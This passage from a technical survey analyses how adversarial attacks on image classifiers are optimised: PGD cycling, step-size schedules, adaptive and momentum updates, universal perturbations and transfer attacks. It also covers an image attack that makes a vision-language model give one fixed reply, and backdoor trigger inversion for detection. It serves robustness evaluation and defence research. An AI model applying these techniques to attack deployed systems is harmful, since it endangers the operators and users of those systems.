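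On all 12 networks, stopping early gave exactly the same accuracy under attack as running PGD in full, and it cut the number of steps by 1.7% to 96%. On eight of the networks, PGD had started to repeat itself within 33 to 88 steps for the median image that survived the attack. On two CIFAR-100 networks, the median surviving image went through all 1,000 steps without a repeat, which is why the reduction there was so small. When PGD did fool the model, it took a median of two or three steps.

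The loops lie on the boundary of the box. For one loop of length two on a CIFAR-10 network, Doldo and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.7 between successive sign vectors, where 1 means identical. About 85% of the signs therefore stay the same from one step to the next, and about 15% flip. The signs that stay the same must belong to pixel values at the limit, which each step pushes outwards and clipping brings back. The other pixel values move back and forth by a full step, as δ does in the one-pixel example.

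To measure how many adversarial examples PGD misses because it cycles, Doldo and colleagues restarted it from a random point whenever it began to cycle. With a total of 500 steps per image, this lowered accuracy on seven CIFAR networks by at most 0.34 percentage points. Cycling on these networks therefore wastes a lot of computation but makes PGD miss few adversarial examples. Sriramanan and colleagues also reported small gains from random restarts.

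### Schedules that shrink the step

Oscillation does more damage in an attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) perturb an image so that the model gives one fixed reply whatever the user asks. They plotted the loss for five sample images under PGD and PGD with momentum, both with a fixed step size. The loss of this targeted attack fell normally at first, but after 100 to 200 steps it began to swing widely, and the attack alternated between success and failure.

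Their remedy is to reduce the step size on a fixed schedule. On most models it starts at 1/255 and is divided by ten after every 100 steps, for 300 steps in total. In the first hundred steps a pixel's value can change by up to 100/255, more than enough to cross a box with ε at 16/255. In the second hundred it can change by up to 10/255, and in the last hundred by only 1/255, so the search can then make only fine adjustments.

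On the attacked model, InternVL-2.5-8B, removing the schedule from the full method reduced its success rate from 100% to 90% on the question used in the search, from 99.6% to 86.7% on rephrased questions, and from 99.6% to 74.7% on unrelated questions. A reply counted as a success only if it matched the target character for character, so a small change in the loss could turn a success into a failure. The attack also returned its last point. Keeping the best point instead, as Pintor and colleagues recommend for PGD, might have recovered part of the drop in success rate without a schedule.

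A cosine schedule replaces the sudden drops with a smooth decline:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right).$$

The step size is $\alpha_0$ at the start, half of that midway through the run and close to zero at the end. It stays large for most of the first half, so the perturbation can cross the box before fine adjustment begins. Both schedules require the user to fix the number of steps in advance, and neither adapts to the progress of the run.

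Auto-PGD, the PGD variant in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, adjusts its step size during the run. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set checkpoints. In a 100-step run the first checkpoint comes after 22 steps, and later ones are closer together. Auto-PGD halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. In the one-pixel cycle every second step lowers the loss, so Auto-PGD would halve the step at the first checkpoint and continue from 0.25. It also uses momentum, which mixes earlier moves into each new one.

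Doldo and colleagues question whether Auto-PGD's step-size rule beats a fixed step. They ran both attacks on the seven CIFAR networks with up to 500 steps per image. On three networks, the two attacks left accuracies within about 1.2 points of each other. On the other four, Auto-PGD left accuracy 7 to 11 points higher, so it was much the weaker attack there. On one of those four, a network by Carmon and colleagues, Auto-PGD left 69.4% accuracy and fixed steps left 62.0%. The lower figure is about what Sriramanan and colleagues measured with plain PGD on a Carmon network. A step-size rule is unlikely to weaken an attack so much on four networks and barely affect it on three, so a fault in how Auto-PGD ran on those four may be the better explanation. The comparison still gives evaluators a good reason to run plain PGD as well.

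Another way to break a cycle is to draw a random step size for each pixel. In the one-pixel example, steps drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.25 leave δ an average of 0.083 from the peak in the long run. A fixed step of 0.25 leaves it 0.125 away on average, but a fixed step of 0.125, the same length as the average random step, leaves it only 0.063 away. Random steps prevent exact repetition, so a single pixel will eventually pass very close to its best value. But thousands of pixels are very unlikely to all be near their best values at the same step. The average step still has to shrink for the perturbation to settle.

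### Updates that keep the gradient's size

The remaining remedies use something other than the plain sign of the gradient. The simplest is to use the raw gradient, as in the four-pixel example at the start, but then the right step size depends on the gradient's scale, which differs from model to model. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) searched step sizes from 1 up to 30,000 or more for raw-gradient attacks, but needed only seven values, between 0.2ε and 2ε, for sign steps.

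They also found that clipping after every step discards much of what the raw gradient provides. Let the limit be 0.1 and α be 0.1, and suppose that a pixel's gradient is 5 at the first step and −1 at the second. The first step would move the pixel to 0.5, and clipping puts it at 0.1. The second step moves it back to 0, so a weak signal has cancelled a strong one. Yang and colleagues instead keep an unclipped running total u:

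$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha\,\nabla L\big(x+\mathrm{clip}(u)\big).$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attack feeds only the clipped copy of u into the network and outputs that copy at the end. In the example, the total goes to 0.5 and then 0.4, so the pixel stays at its limit of 0.1. However, a pixel whose gradient has really reversed needs several steps to get back inside the box.

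Yang and colleagues tested this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε at 8/255 and tuned the step size separately for each method. The table gives the network's accuracy under attack and the share of pixel values that ended at the limit.

| Update | Accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | At the limit after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign (PGD) | 65.5% | 46.7% | 43.2% | 86.9% |
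| Raw gradient, clipped at every step | 58.7% | 46.7% | 44.5% | 59.1% |
| Raw gradient, delayed clipping | 55.7% | 45.1% | 42.9% | 70.6% |

PGD started from a random point and the other two from the unperturbed image, so the first column doesn't isolate the effect of the update. After seven steps, delayed clipping was ahead by only 0.3 points. Across 19 further combinations of network and ε, it always matched or beat PGD, by at most 1.15 points. On the same CIFAR-10 network with ε at 16/255, its lead shrank as the number of steps rose to 20.

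Yang and colleagues explain the success of sign steps with an upper bound on how much the loss can rise in one step, which grows with the distance the pixels move. This bound does not show that moving farther raises the loss. Their measurements are evidence against the simple idea that moving pixels farther makes an attack stronger, since delayed clipping was a stronger attack than PGD but left fewer pixels at the maximum allowed change.

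Replacing the first two of Auto-PGD's 100 steps with delayed-clipping steps reduced accuracy by between 0 and 0.33 points on 11 networks. The better start still makes a difference at the end of a long run, but only a small one.

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) keeps some of the sign's scaling but computes it from gradients across the whole run. The sign divides $g_i$ by $\sqrt{g_i^2}$, the size of the current gradient alone. Dividing instead by the square root of the average of all squared gradients so far, and shrinking α as $1/\sqrt{t}$, gives AdaGrad, an established method for training models. On $-(\delta-0.3)^2/2$ with α = 0.25, AdaGrad moves δ to 0.25, 0.291 and 0.298. The average still includes the large slope from the start, so the small slope near the peak produces a small step.

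Their own attack, AdaMI, applies the same idea to momentum. At each step it computes

$$m \leftarrow \mu m + \frac{g}{\|g\|_1},\qquad v_i \leftarrow \beta v_i+(1-\beta)m_i^2,\qquad \delta_i \leftarrow \Pi\!\left(\delta_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt t}\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}}\right),$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, μ sets how much past movement counts, and β sets how slowly the average forgets. At β = 0 the last fraction is simply the sign of $m_i$, as in the momentum version of the sign attack, MI-FGSM.

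Tao, Long and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges for concave objectives, but image classifiers don't meet this assumption. The proof is also about the average of all the points visited, while the algorithm returns the last one.

The measured gains on attacked models are small. With ε at 8/255 and ten steps, MI-FGSM and AdaMI both fooled ResNet-34 on all 1,000 ImageNet pictures, so this test could not show whether one was better. When a single perturbation was used to attack three networks at once, AdaMI raised the success rates from MI-FGSM's 97.5%, 95.7% and 93.1% to 98.2%, 96.6% and 96.2%. Replacing plain sign steps with AdaGrad raised them from 91.9%, 84.4% and 80.1% to 94.2%, 88.0% and 83.5%.

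An average that gives less weight to older gradients can shrink again when gradients become small, and the step then grows. Tao, Dai and colleagues prevent this by replacing the current value of $1/|m_i|$ for each pixel with its smallest value so far, so the multiplier never increases. With this rule and the raw gradient of $-(\delta-0.3)^2/2$, $\delta$ moves to 0.25, 0.292 and 0.299, approaching 0.3 instead of cycling endlessly.

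The proof again gives the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate for concave objectives, provided that α also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$. The experiments use a constant α, so the theorem does not cover them. On $-|\delta-0.3|$ the constant version without momentum would still cycle, because the slope always has size 1 and the multiplier never falls. As printed, the algorithm would also hardly change a 224-by-224 colour image. Every multiplier starts at 1, and dividing the gradient by the sum of its absolute entries makes a typical entry about 1/150,000, so the multiplier would stay at 1. The code behind the results presumably scales the gradient differently.

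### Gains on other models

Most of the reported improvement is in transfer attacks, where someone searches on a model whose gradients they can compute, then tries the resulting image on a different model. The table compares three new updates with the sign-based attack each was meant to improve. All the attacks took ten steps on ImageNet pictures, and the last column gives their success on Inception-v3, which was not used in the search.

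| New update | Attack it replaces | Attacked model and ε | Success on attacked model | Success on Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed clipping | PGD | ResNet-50, 8/255 | 99.97% → 99.30% | 29.0% → 34.8% |
| AdaMI | MI-FGSM | ResNet-34, 8/255 | 100% → 100% | 36.8% → 38.4% |
| Decreasing multipliers | MI-FGSM | ResNet-50, 16/255 | 100% → 100% | 36.3% → 41.3% |

None of the three updates found more adversarial examples on the attacked model. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 8/255, delayed clipping slightly lowered success on that model, from 98.8% to 98.2%, but raised it by 13 to 14 points on three other undefended networks. These updates would therefore probably help little when an evaluator has full access to a model, and are more useful to an attacker who cannot compute the target's gradients.

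The transfer gains may not come from better convergence either. Tao, Dai and colleagues observe that a basic iterated sign attack transfers worse when it runs longer, and they blame overshoot and oscillation. Its success on Inception-v3 fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with 20. But this attack uses steps of ε/T, where T is the number of steps, so each step in the 20-step run is a tenth as long as in the two-step run. After ten steps, it also fooled ResNet-50, the model it was attacking, on 99.7% of the pictures. It seems more likely that a longer search fits the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that Inception-v3 does not share. Tao, Long and colleagues mention this kind of overfitting as a possible reason why transfer results differ between datasets.

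The comparisons also used settings that favour the new methods. Tao, Dai and colleagues searched for the best α for their own update between two and four times ε/T, but left MI-FGSM at its standard ε/T. With that step, MI-FGSM reaches the edge of the box after ten steps only in pixels where the sign of its update never changed. A fairer test would tune MI-FGSM's step as well. AdaMI's perturbations also distorted the pictures more, scoring 34.6 on a standard measure of image distortion against 30.3 for MI-FGSM. These larger changes may partly explain why AdaMI's perturbations transfer better.

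The effect of decreasing multipliers also depends on the attack and the target. Adding them to MEF, a stronger transfer attack, raised success on Inception-v3 from 91.2% to 93.4% but lowered it on ViT-B, a transformer-based classifier, from 65.3% to 58.7%. Tao, Dai and colleagues found larger gains with models that match pictures to captions. One attack searched on a version of CLIP, with ε at 8/255 and ten steps, and was then tested on another such model, TCL. It succeeded for 25.2% of pictures with ordinary sign steps and 33.4% with the decreasing multipliers. On the CLIP model itself, both versions succeeded every time.

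## What does gradient noise do when one perturbation must work on many inputs?

A change to one pixel often raises the loss on some images and lowers it on others, so the direction of an SGD step depends partly on which images are in the batch. On ordinary classifiers, this noise doesn't stop the search. Shafahi and colleagues compared sign steps on random batches with the older image-by-image method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, giving both ten passes over the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs. On new photographs, the batch method cut Inception-v1's accuracy from 69.7% to 19.8%, while the older method cut it to 40.7% and took 20 times as long. Noise can still weaken the perturbation, especially when few images are available for the search.

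### How often a pixel moves the wrong way

For one pixel, let $\bar g$ be the average gradient over all images and s its standard deviation from image to image. The average over a random batch of n images has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt n$. If the noise is normally distributed, the batch gives the pixel the wrong sign with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\bar g|\sqrt n}{s}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If $\bar g$ is a tenth of s, the sign is wrong about 34% of the time with batches of 16 and 5% with batches of 256.

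An error rate of 34% does less damage than one might expect. With sign steps of ε/10, a pixel that starts at zero has 21 possible values between −ε and ε. It drifts towards the correct limit, where clipping stops it, and in the long run it stays an average of 1.1 steps away. Pixels with a weaker signal suffer more. If $\bar g$ is only a hundredth of s, batches of 16 give the wrong sign 48% of the time and leave the pixel 7.7 steps from its limit on average. Batches of 256 reduce this to 3.3 steps. (These figures assume that $\bar g$ stays the same as the perturbation changes.)

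Larger batches can't remove the error from using a limited set of training images. For the weak pixel, even the exact gradient over 500 training images has a 41% chance of pointing the wrong way for images in general. With 10,000 images, the chance is 16%. Shafahi and colleagues found that their attack on Inception-v3 became much stronger once they used more than 1,000 training images, which is the number of ImageNet labels. With 5,000 images, their perturbations worked about as well on new images as on the training set.

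Assuming a normal distribution also hides a problem with sign steps. Suppose one image in ten has a gradient of +10 at some pixel and the other nine have −1. The average is +0.1, so moving the pixel up raises the average loss. But with batches of one image, sign steps move it down nine times out of ten, and more steps push it further down. Raw-gradient steps would drift upwards, because they keep the size of each gradient. The better direction depends on the goal. Moving the pixel down raises the loss on nine of the ten images, so sign steps might fool the model on more images even though they lower the average loss.

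### Gradient aggregation

A similar cancellation can happen between two successive batches. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, illustrate it with these gradients for four pixels:

$$g_1=(-0.01,\;0.10,\;0.05,\;0.70),\qquad g_2=(1.00,\;0.02,\;0.30,\;-0.01).$$

The two gradients have signs (−1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1), so two sign steps change the pixels by (0, 2α, 2α, 0). The first and last pixels don't change, even though they have the largest values in the summed gradient, (0.99, 0.12, 0.35, 0.69). Taking the sign after adding the gradients would increase all four pixels. Liu and colleagues call this "gradient vanishing", but it differs from the saturated losses described earlier because the gradients here are large.

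Their remedy, stochastic gradient aggregation, adds up many noisy gradients before it changes the perturbation. For the network VGG-16, it works as follows:

1. Take a large batch of 250 images and make a temporary copy of δ.
2. Draw 10 of these images, compute their average gradient at the copy, and add it to a running total.
3. Move the copy by one sign step, clip it, and repeat from step 2 until there are 100 gradients in the total.
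4. Discard the copy and move the real δ by one sign step in the direction of the total.

Only the last step changes the real perturbation, so small gradients of opposite sign can no longer cancel large ones. Because the copy moves, the total also includes gradients from many points around δ, and combining them should smooth out small bumps in the loss.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five ImageNet networks with 10,000 training images and ε at 10/255. They measured the share of 50,000 other photographs whose label changed. The table averages their results over the five networks. "Other networks" means the four that the search did not use.

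| Method | Attacked network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on batches | 92.8% | 56.1% |
| PGD with momentum | 95.2% | 58.6% |
| Gradient aggregation | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| Aggregation with momentum | 95.9% | 63.9% |

On the attacked network, momentum alone gave almost the same gain as aggregation. Momentum needs no extra gradients, whereas aggregation on VGG-16 uses each image about four times per pass. In a sign attack, momentum also leaves the length of each step unchanged, so its gain probably comes from making the gradient signs steadier. This is fairly direct evidence that gradient noise weakens the plain attack, though only by two or three points here.

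Liu and colleagues checked whether aggregation does better only because it computes more gradients. Their control computes equally many but updates δ after each small batch, and aggregation did much better. But each of the control's sign steps uses only 10 images, so the steps are especially noisy. A better control would run plain PGD for four times as many passes with its usual batches of 250.

An independent comparison mostly confirms the benefit of aggregation. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the published aggregation code on the same five networks, attacking one at a time and averaging success over all five. With 10,000 images, aggregation beat plain PGD by 4.1 to 8.1 points for four of the attacked networks and lost by 0.8 points for the fifth, AlexNet. On VGG-16, aggregation took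 89 minutes and plain PGD 28.

The difference is much larger with 500 training images. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, average success on the attacked network was 60.4% for plain PGD and 77.9% for aggregation. On ResNet-152, plain PGD changed the labels of 18.9% of photographs, compared with 90.3% with 10,000 training images. Part of this drop may come from taking too few steps. Liu and colleagues' settings are 20 passes in batches of 250, which gives plain PGD 40 steps on 500 images. Shafahi and colleagues made 100 passes when they used 500 images.

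Momentum also recovers much of the lost success rate. Zhang and colleagues used 500 images to attack AlexNet and VGG-16 with one perturbation. The success rate on VGG-16 was 58.5% with plain PGD, 86.1% with momentum and 90.7% with aggregation. An evaluator with few images should therefore try momentum and more passes before aggregation, which takes more computation.

### Can noise help?

At a local optimum inside the box, the gradient of the average loss is zero, but the gradients for individual images usually aren't. They cancel only when all the images are included, so a small random batch can still move δ, and may carry it through a region of lower loss to a higher peak. Liu and colleagues take this idea from research on training networks, where training with small batches tends to end in flatter regions of the loss. They expect a perturbation from a flat region to work better on new images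 and other networks, because small differences in the images or the network change its loss less.

As evidence, they report that average success over the five networks first rises with batch size, then falls for very large batches. But larger batches also meant fewer sign steps in that experiment. With 10,000 images and 20 passes, for example, batches of 250 allow 800 steps, while batches of 5,000 allow 40. Having too few steps could explain the fall just as well. The experiment would have to keep the number of steps fixed to show that noise itself helps.

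Zhang and colleagues deliberately vary the network and the images instead of relying on random batches. Before each update to the perturbation, they make small changes to the network's weights that lower the loss on the current batch, then do the same to the images. The perturbation must then raise the loss on these altered images in the altered network. They also replace plain sign steps with Adam, a standard optimiser that averages recent gradients and divides the average by their typical size.

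With 500 images, their method changed an average of 92.3% of labels on the attacked network, 14 points more than aggregation. With 10,000 images it reached 95.9%, the same as Liu and colleagues had reported for aggregation with momentum. On VGG-16 it took 141 minutes, five times as long as plain PGD. The extra variation therefore seems to help mainly when there are few images, probably because it keeps δ from overfitting to those images and the network's exact weights.

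### Why plain SGD lost on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 test in which plain SGD did far worse than PGD looks at first like strong evidence that noise defeats SGD. Shafahi and colleagues also tried momentum and Adam, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale and a step size of 1 for every optimiser:

| Optimiser | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 42.56% |
| SGD with momentum | 13.08% |
| Adam | 13.30% |
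| PGD (sign steps) | 13.79% |

But plain SGD may simply have been too slow. With a step size of 1, PGD moves every pixel by 1, while plain SGD moves each pixel by its gradient. If a pixel's average gradient were 0.01, 160 SGD steps would move it by only 1.6, a fifth of the way to the limit. PGD's sign steps could reach the limit in eight.

Results with momentum can't show whether plain SGD fails because of noisy gradients or short steps, because momentum changes both the noise and the step length. With the common setting of 0.9, each update adds the new gradient to 90% of the previous update. Under a steady gradient, the updates grow to ten times the size of a plain SGD step. Random noise grows by a factor of only about 2.3, because independent errors partly cancel. The signal is then 4.4 times stronger relative to the noise, as it would be with batches 19 times larger. Separating the two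 explanations would require tuning the step size for each optimiser and then varying the batch size. Shafahi and colleagues note that methods with normalised gradients are less sensitive to the step size, which fits the idea that plain SGD's steps were too short.

In a second comparison, SGD did better than four other optimisers, including Adam and Adagrad. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for perturbations that still work after a random mix of small rotations, shifts, shears, and changes of scale, contrast and brightness, as could happen to a sticker on a camera lens. They attacked Inception-v3 and counted a transformation as a success if the transformed perturbation changed the labels of more than 60% of test images. SGD succeeded for 63.1% of random transformations, and the other optimisers for between 58.3% and 62.3%.

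The two results don't conflict, because Xu and Singh's SGD uses momentum. SGD with momentum was also the best optimiser in the CIFAR-10 test, by a small margin. Neither study shows that SGD with momentum is better than Adam. When Xu and Singh repeated the SGD search ten times, the standard deviation of its score was 8.6 points, larger than the 4.8-point gap between the best and worst of the five optimisers.

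The scoring rule probably adds to this variation. The SGD perturbation changed an average of 64.8% of labels after transformation, just above the 60% needed for a success, so a small change in its strength can turn many successes into failures.

### When one image dominates the average

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to images that the perturbation has already fooled. Its derivative with respect to the true label's logit, $p_y-1$, is −0.999 for an image whose true label has probability 0.001, but only −0.001 for one whose true label has probability 0.999. If both images' logits are equally sensitive to the pixels, the fooled image contributes about a thousand times as much to the batch's gradient.

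Shafahi and colleagues cap each image's loss at β. An image whose loss exceeds β has zero gradient, so the other images determine the step. On Inception-v3, a cap of 9 gave a stronger attack than no cap in runs on five random subsets of the training data. A loss of 9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.0001 for the true label. With 1,000 labels, the network must already mislabel any image whose loss exceeds log 1,000, about 6.9, because the true label has less than the average probability. A cap of 9 therefore removes only images that are already fooled, but fooled images with losses below 9 still have a large influence.

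The cap also reduces the noise between batches, because an image with a very large loss can no longer determine the step whenever it is drawn. In the earlier example with ten images, suppose the image with the gradient of +10 has reached the cap. Its gradient becomes zero, so the average gradient becomes −0.9, which has the same sign as the gradients of the other nine images.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) instead gives each input its own weights. It looks for the smallest perturbation δ that satisfies a set of constraints on every input, and it raises the weight of a constraint while δ violates it. The search therefore concentrates on the inputs whose constraints are still violated. This could create the opposite problem, since an image that is very hard to fool would keep gaining weight and could force a larger perturbation on all the others.

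### Random transformations and randomised defences

A defence that randomly shifts or resizes its input adds gradient noise even when the attack targets a single image. The attacker is trying to optimise the average loss over the defence's random choices, so the usual remedy is to sample several choices and average their gradients. Averaging 16 independent samples reduces the noise's standard deviation by a factor of four, as with a batch of 16 images. Pintor and colleagues used this method in their repaired attack on random input transformations.

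A universal perturbation that has to survive random transformations has both kinds of noise. Suppose that each step applies K random transformations to δ and tests each of them on the same B images. The variance of the average gradient at one pixel is then

$$\frac{v_{\text{image}}}{B}+\frac{v_{\text{transformation}}}{K}+\frac{v_{\text{both}}}{BK},$$

where the last term covers differences that depend on the particular pairing of image and transformation. If all three v's equal 1, with B = 32 and K = 738, the variance is 0.033. Doubling K barely changes it, but doubling B almost halves it. More transformations are therefore a poor use of computation once the images contribute most of the noise.

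Xu and Singh chose 738 transformations for a different reason. They wanted to estimate the share of transformations that a perturbation survives to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. A standard bound requires

$$n\ge\frac{\log(2/0.05)}{2\times0.05^2}\approx 738.$$

This bound concerns the measured success rate and does not guarantee an accurate gradient.

Averaging over transformations also changes the problem that the search solves. Xu and Singh's standard perturbation changed 95.5% of labels on Inception-v3 when they added it unaltered, but only 13.6% on average after a random transformation from the full set. Their algorithm, RobustUAP, reached 91.3% and 75.3% in the same two tests. The standard search had found a strong perturbation for an objective that left out the transformations, so its low score after transformation was not a failure of optimisation.

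RobustUAP takes repeated sign steps on each batch until the perturbation survives enough transformations, then moves to the next batch. It succeeded for 86.4% of transformations by Xu and Singh's scoring rule, compared with 63.1% for SGD with momentum, but took almost four times as long. When limited to SGD's running time, it still scored 72.0% and also beat SGD on the other three transformation sets, by 0.8 to 3 points. SGD reached only about 65% with five times as many steps, so a lack of steps doesn't explain the gap.

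Zhang and colleagues tested universal perturbations against DiffPure, a defence that adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. They computed the perturbations without the defence in place. Plain PGD and aggregation both changed an average of 37.8% of labels, and their own method changed 39.7%. Better optimisation against the undefended network therefore gave almost no advantage against DiffPure. They did not test whether an attacker could succeed by averaging gradients through the defence.

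### Reducing the noise without larger batches

Variance reduction uses an occasional exact gradient to correct the noisy ones. The search stores a snapshot $\tilde\delta$ of the perturbation and computes the exact gradient $\nabla F(\tilde\delta)$ over all training images. For each later batch B it uses

$$\nabla F_B(\delta)-\nabla F_B(\tilde\delta)+\nabla F(\tilde\delta),$$

where $F_B$ is the average loss on the batch.

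Two images might have gradients of 3 and −1 at one pixel at the snapshot, with an average of 1. After δ has moved a little, the gradients are 2.8 and −1.1, with an average of 0.85. An ordinary step on the second image would use −1.1, which has the wrong sign. The corrected gradient is 2.8 − 3 + 1 = 0.8 for the first image and −1.1 − (−1) + 1 = 0.9 for the second, so both have the same sign as the average.

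Each corrected step requires two batch gradients, and each new snapshot requires a full pass through the data. The correction works only while an image's gradient at δ resembles its gradient at the snapshot. Sign steps with a large α could soon move δ too far from the snapshot for the correction to work, and on a jagged loss the correction might never help.

*A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) adapts the idea for attackers who can't compute gradients and must estimate them from differences in the model's output. It tests the method on universal perturbations for images from a single class, against a classifier trained with defensive distillation.

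Another option is to use all the data at every step. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) does this for neural networks that recover messages from noisy transmissions. Its first attack follows the exact average gradient over all the samples, which removes batch noise but takes a lot of computation. Its second attack smooths each sample's loss by averaging over random noise, then takes the gradient $g$ of each smoothed loss. It computes a single direction in closed form from the gradients' second-moment matrix, the average of $gg^\top$ over the samples. Because $g$ and $-g$ contribute equally to this matrix, it identifies a line along which the gradients are large but not whether they point the same way along it. If half the gradients point each way, a perturbation along that line may do little to increase the average loss.

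Batch noise also affects searches that don't use gradients. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of perturbations, scores them on a batch of images, and combines and randomly alters the best ones. The algorithm switches to another batch after several generations to avoid fitting the perturbation to a single set of images. In one illustrated run, the share of misclassified images rose from 0.5156 to 0.5469 over 64 generations while the perturbation became less visible. Those shares equal 33/64 and 35/64, so if the batch held 64 images, the gain was only two images, well within the variation to expect from changing the batch.

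## Why does the search for a backdoor trigger settle on the wrong pattern?

A search for a planted trigger can return the wrong pattern because the optimiser gets stuck or because another pattern satisfies the objective just as well. Both problems occur in Neural Cleanse, the method by Wang and colleagues that most later work on trigger inversion builds on.

For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that sends any image to that label. It then looks for one label whose pattern is far smaller than the rest. A planted trigger sends any image to the target label, so the smallest pattern for that label can't be larger than the trigger. Neural Cleanse compares the patterns using an anomaly index, which measures how far a pattern's size is from the median in units of the typical spread. It marks the model as backdoored if an index is above 2.

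Suppose the median pattern size is 60 pixels and half of the labels have patterns within 8 pixels of that size. With the usual scaling factor of 1.48, the unit of spread is 11.9 pixels. A 20-pixel trigger has an index of 3.4. If the search stops at a 45-pixel pattern for that label, the index is only 1.3 and the model passes as clean. The search doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, but the pattern it finds has to be small enough to stand out.

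### How the mask and the pattern interfere

At each pixel, Neural Cleanse combines the image's value x with a pattern value p, using a mask value m between 0 and 1:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,p.$$

At m = 0 the pixel keeps its own value, and at m = 1 it takes the pattern's. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the new value x′. One unit of m changes x′ by p − x, and one unit of p changes it by m, so the chain rule gives

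$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = (p-x)\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = m\,g.$$

Where the mask is close to zero, the pattern's gradient is also close to zero, even if a different colour would help a lot. The mask's gradient depends on the pattern's current colour. If that colour is on the wrong side of x, gradient descent lowers the mask at a pixel that belongs to the trigger.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 and its best value for the trigger is 1, pure white. The loss is −x′, so g = −1, and the size penalty is 0.1m. The search starts at m = 0.05 and p = 0.1 with a step size of 0.1. The pattern is darker than the image, so raising the mask would darken the pixel. The steps therefore lower m from 0.05 to 0.03, 0.0105 and then 0, while p rises only from 0.1 to 0.109. At m = 0 the pattern's gradient is exactly zero, and the mask's gradient still pushes m down. The search is stuck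 at a local optimum with a total of −0.2, although m = 1 and p = 1 would give −0.9. If p starts at 0.5 instead, the search reaches the better solution, so the outcome depends on the starting colour.

The small factor m is less of a problem in real searches. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used Adam for all their experiments in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, including those with Neural Cleanse. Adam largely offsets the factor by rescaling each gradient, but it doesn't correct the sign of the mask's gradient.

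The size penalty also favours faint, widespread patterns. It adds up the mask values, so a hundred pixels at 0.05 add the same penalty as five at 1. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse ten times on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, looking for a pattern that makes it classify planes as dogs. A large share of the mask values fell between 0 and 0.1. One trigger changed 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of test images. When they removed the faintest changes first, the success rate began to drop quickly at about 150 pixels.

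### Searching without a mask

Tao and colleagues replace the mask and pattern with two unbounded numbers for each colour value, $b_+$ for brightening and $b_-$ for darkening:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(x + 255\,s(b_+) - 255\,s(b_-)\big),\qquad s(b)=\tfrac12(\tanh b+1).$$

The function s rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The size penalty adds up a stretched version of s over all pixels, counting only the largest of each pixel's three colour changes. A single function running from full darkening to full brightening would be steepest at "no change", so a search would be unlikely to settle there. With two functions, both are nearly flat at "no change".

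The gradient with respect to $b_+$ is g times the slope of s times 255. That slope is always positive, so the gradient has the right sign whatever the other variables are, which removes the trap in the one-pixel example. The signal can still be weak, because at b = −3, where the pixel changes by less than one brightness level out of 255, the slope of s is a hundredth of its value at b = 0.

The results below are for networks without a planted backdoor, so both methods were looking for natural triggers. The middle column shows Neural Cleanse's success rate after Tao and colleagues shrank its triggers to the size of their own by removing the faintest changes.

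| Test | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse, cut to equal size | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average over all pairs of classes | 65.52% | 39.83% | 78.22% |
| ImageNet, turtle to kangaroo | 28% (about 27,000 pixels) | 22% (822 pixels) | 70% (822 pixels) |

The new method took 4 minutes on the ImageNet pair, compared with 9 for Neural Cleanse. Over eight ImageNet pairs, the new method's average success rate was 62%, versus 42% for Neural Cleanse, which changed about half of all pixels each time.

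Some of these gaps have causes other than local optima. Neural Cleanse minimises the sum of the mask values, so comparing triggers by pixel count measures something it did not try to reduce. Both methods also required 90% success on the 50 photographs used in the search. A trigger that passes this threshold but works on only 28% of new photographs has overfitted, which is easy when the trigger consists of tens of thousands of faint changes. On the kangaroo pair, removing 97% of the changed pixels lowered the success rate on new images by only 6 percentage points, so most of those pixels had little effect.

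Tao and colleagues also plot the loss around the best trigger along two random directions. The loss has several dips for Neural Cleanse but slopes smoothly to the bottom for their own method. Two directions out of thousands are too few to show how often a search gets stuck in such dips.

The improvement matters less for detecting planted triggers. Tao and colleagues added their search to an existing scanner based on Neural Cleanse and tested it on 300 models from the TrojAI competition. Accuracy rose by 2%, or about six models, from close to 90%. The recovered triggers became smaller, in one case going from 381 pixels to 86. But a detector only needs the triggers it recovers from backdoored models to be clearly smaller than those from clean models, and for most small patches the older search already achieved this.

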